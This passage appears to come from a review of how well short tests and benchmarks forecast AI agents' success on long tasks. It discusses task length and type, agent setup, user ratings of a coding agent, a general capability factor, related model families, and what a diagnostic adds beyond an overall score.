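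Longer tests may forecast somewhat better. Success on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes correlated 0.96 with success on the longest tasks, as did success on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. The correlation for the shortest tasks was 0.91. They may have been too easy to separate the best models, since GLM-4.5 Air was already the weakest of the top four on the 5-to-30-minute tasks. With ten models, though, the difference between 0.91 and 0.96 could easily be chance.

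The kind of task can matter more than its length. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.2 are within about a point of each other in both of the first two columns. But on the longer software tasks, Mistral Small succeeded 70% of the time and Llama 12%. Llama did better on the longer web research tasks, succeeding on 68% of them compared with 46% for Mistral Small. A company that wants an agent to write software would learn more from software results than from an average over all tasks.

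The agent's setup matters too. In the second setup, the model could save notes to a notepad that it saw at every step. The notepad didn't improve any model's results on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score from 0.85 to 0.71. A forecast made for one setup may be too high for another, even with the same model.

Khanal and colleagues used different tasks at each length, so their figures can't show how much of the decline comes from length itself. This matters less for a forecast, because the company only needs to know whether the short results predict the long ones.

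### Users' ratings

A benchmark may also poorly represent everyday work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied more than 36,000 sessions in which some 15,000 people used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own projects. Users could rate each finished piece of work from one to five stars, and they did so in about 5% of the sessions.

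The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. They sorted the sessions into seven kinds of task, such as writing tests or starting a program from scratch, and matched each kind with a benchmark. Then they checked whether the newer model's ratings rose most on the kinds of task where its benchmark score rose most. The correlation was 0.66 for the first pair of models and −0.11 for the second. They conclude that benchmark gains don't always carry over to users.

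The second correlation is unreliable. The paper gives it as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the table, but the seven pairs of numbers in the table give about +0.30. The same calculation for the first correlation gives 0.63, close to the published figure. Even if both published figures were right, seven data points would be too few to show that the correlations differ. The 95% interval is −0.18 to 0.94 for the first and −0.80 to 0.70 for the second.

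Each of these correlations compares kinds of task within a single pair of models, so it also doesn't measure how well benchmarks rank models. That would require ratings for many models, and this study had three.

A simpler comparison in the same data is more convincing. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it about 8% lower overall, a statistically significant difference, and preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task. In the first comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did better than its predecessor both on the benchmarks and with users.

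This doesn't mean GPT-5 would do worse on long unattended runs. Users sent a median of ten messages per session, so they were steering the agent as it worked. Their ratings correlated only 0.12 with whether the agent had pushed code to a shared project, which is a rough sign that the work was usable. Like a supervisor's rating of an employee, a star rating probably reflects manner and communication as well as results. Chen and colleagues' measure is relevant to companies whose staff work alongside an agent, but companies that leave an agent to work alone need a different one.

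### Why almost any test correlates with agents' success

Some models are better than others at nearly everything. In Hou and colleagues' data, a single general dimension accounts for 39% of the variation in scores on the 13 psychological tasks, and it correlates 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's size. A test can therefore forecast agents' success without measuring anything specific to agents. If a test and success on long runs each correlate 0.90 with general capability and share nothing else, they will correlate 0.81 with each other. That is about as strong as the correlation between PACE's forecasts and the results on its best benchmark.

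Such a test would still help people choose between very different models, much as tests of general mental ability help employers. But its scores would have zero correlation with success among models of equal general capability.

Evidence for a forecast can look stronger than it is when the tested models are closely related. Of the 14 models in PACE, 11 have at least one close relative in the set: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex, two versions of Gemini 3, three Claude models, and two each from Kimi and MiniMax. When the researchers left out one of these 11, at least one related model stayed in the group they used for fitting. The forecast may then depend partly on the similarity between the two, and it could be worse for a model from a new developer.

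Related models also reduce the amount of independent evidence. The average correlation across PACE's four benchmarks is 0.74, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.91 if the 14 models are independent. But the models come from only eight developers, and if each developer's models were so alike that they counted as one, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.95. The correct interval lies between these two. Leaving out whole model families at a time, as Hou and colleagues did, would give a fairer test.

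Training is a third complication. GLM-4.5-Air scored 20% higher than Llama 4 Scout, a model of similar size, on APTBench's software questions, and Qin and colleagues attribute gaps like this to training data aimed at agent work. Such training may make a model a better agent, which the test should detect, or it may only make the model familiar with questions taken from agents' records. If developers who train on such records also put more effort into their agents generally, test scores and agent results will rise together even if the test measures little more than familiarity.

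That relationship could stop holding once developers train models for the test. Song and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the 100 questions could train a model on them and raise its forecast without making it a better agent. They suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping them private until the test.

### Does a diagnostic add anything to an overall score?

Most developers already have a model's results on a range of benchmarks, so they need to know what a diagnostic would add. As with hiring tests, that depends largely on how much the diagnostic overlaps with the benchmarks.

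Suppose that a model's overall benchmark score correlates 0.80 with success on long runs and a new diagnostic correlates 0.75. If the score and the diagnostic correlate 0.85 with each other, using both to predict success raises the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.81. If they correlate 0.50, using both raises it to 0.90. The diagnostic is worth adding only in the second case, even though its own correlation with success is the same in both.

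None of the studies with agent results made this comparison. Song and colleagues compared PACE with the lasso, a similar method, and a random sample of the agent benchmark's own tasks. PACE matched the accuracy of the random sample at about a hundredth of the cost. But Song and colleagues did not check whether a plain average over the 19 ordinary benchmarks would have forecast just as well. Qin and colleagues compared their questions with individual benchmarks such as MMLU, using a partly different set of models for each, and did not combine the questions with the benchmarks. Khanal and colleagues had no outside benchmark score to use as a baseline.

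Hou and colleagues came closest, but they forecast scores on other cognitive tasks, not agents' success. They first forecast a model's score on each task from the general dimension of the other 12 tasks. Then they added the model's scores on tasks from the same group, such as working memory or social reasoning. This reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from −6% to 6%, and about one in seven random groupings of the tasks did at least as well. Grouping tasks by the ability they supposedly test therefore did not reliably improve the forecasts beyond the general dimension.

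This is weak evidence against special cognitive diagnostics, because the test could have missed a real effect. When Hou and colleagues simulated data with groups about as distinct as they are in people, the improvement in the forecast was statistically clear in only 26 of 100 simulations.

Researchers could test a diagnostic directly by forecasting agents' success from an overall score, then checking whether the diagnostic predicts the forecast's errors in model families left out of the fitting. The more the diagnostic overlaps with the overall score, the more models they would need. In the example where the diagnostic largely repeats the overall score, they would need about 160 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting its contribution. With an overlap of only 0.50, they would need about 16.
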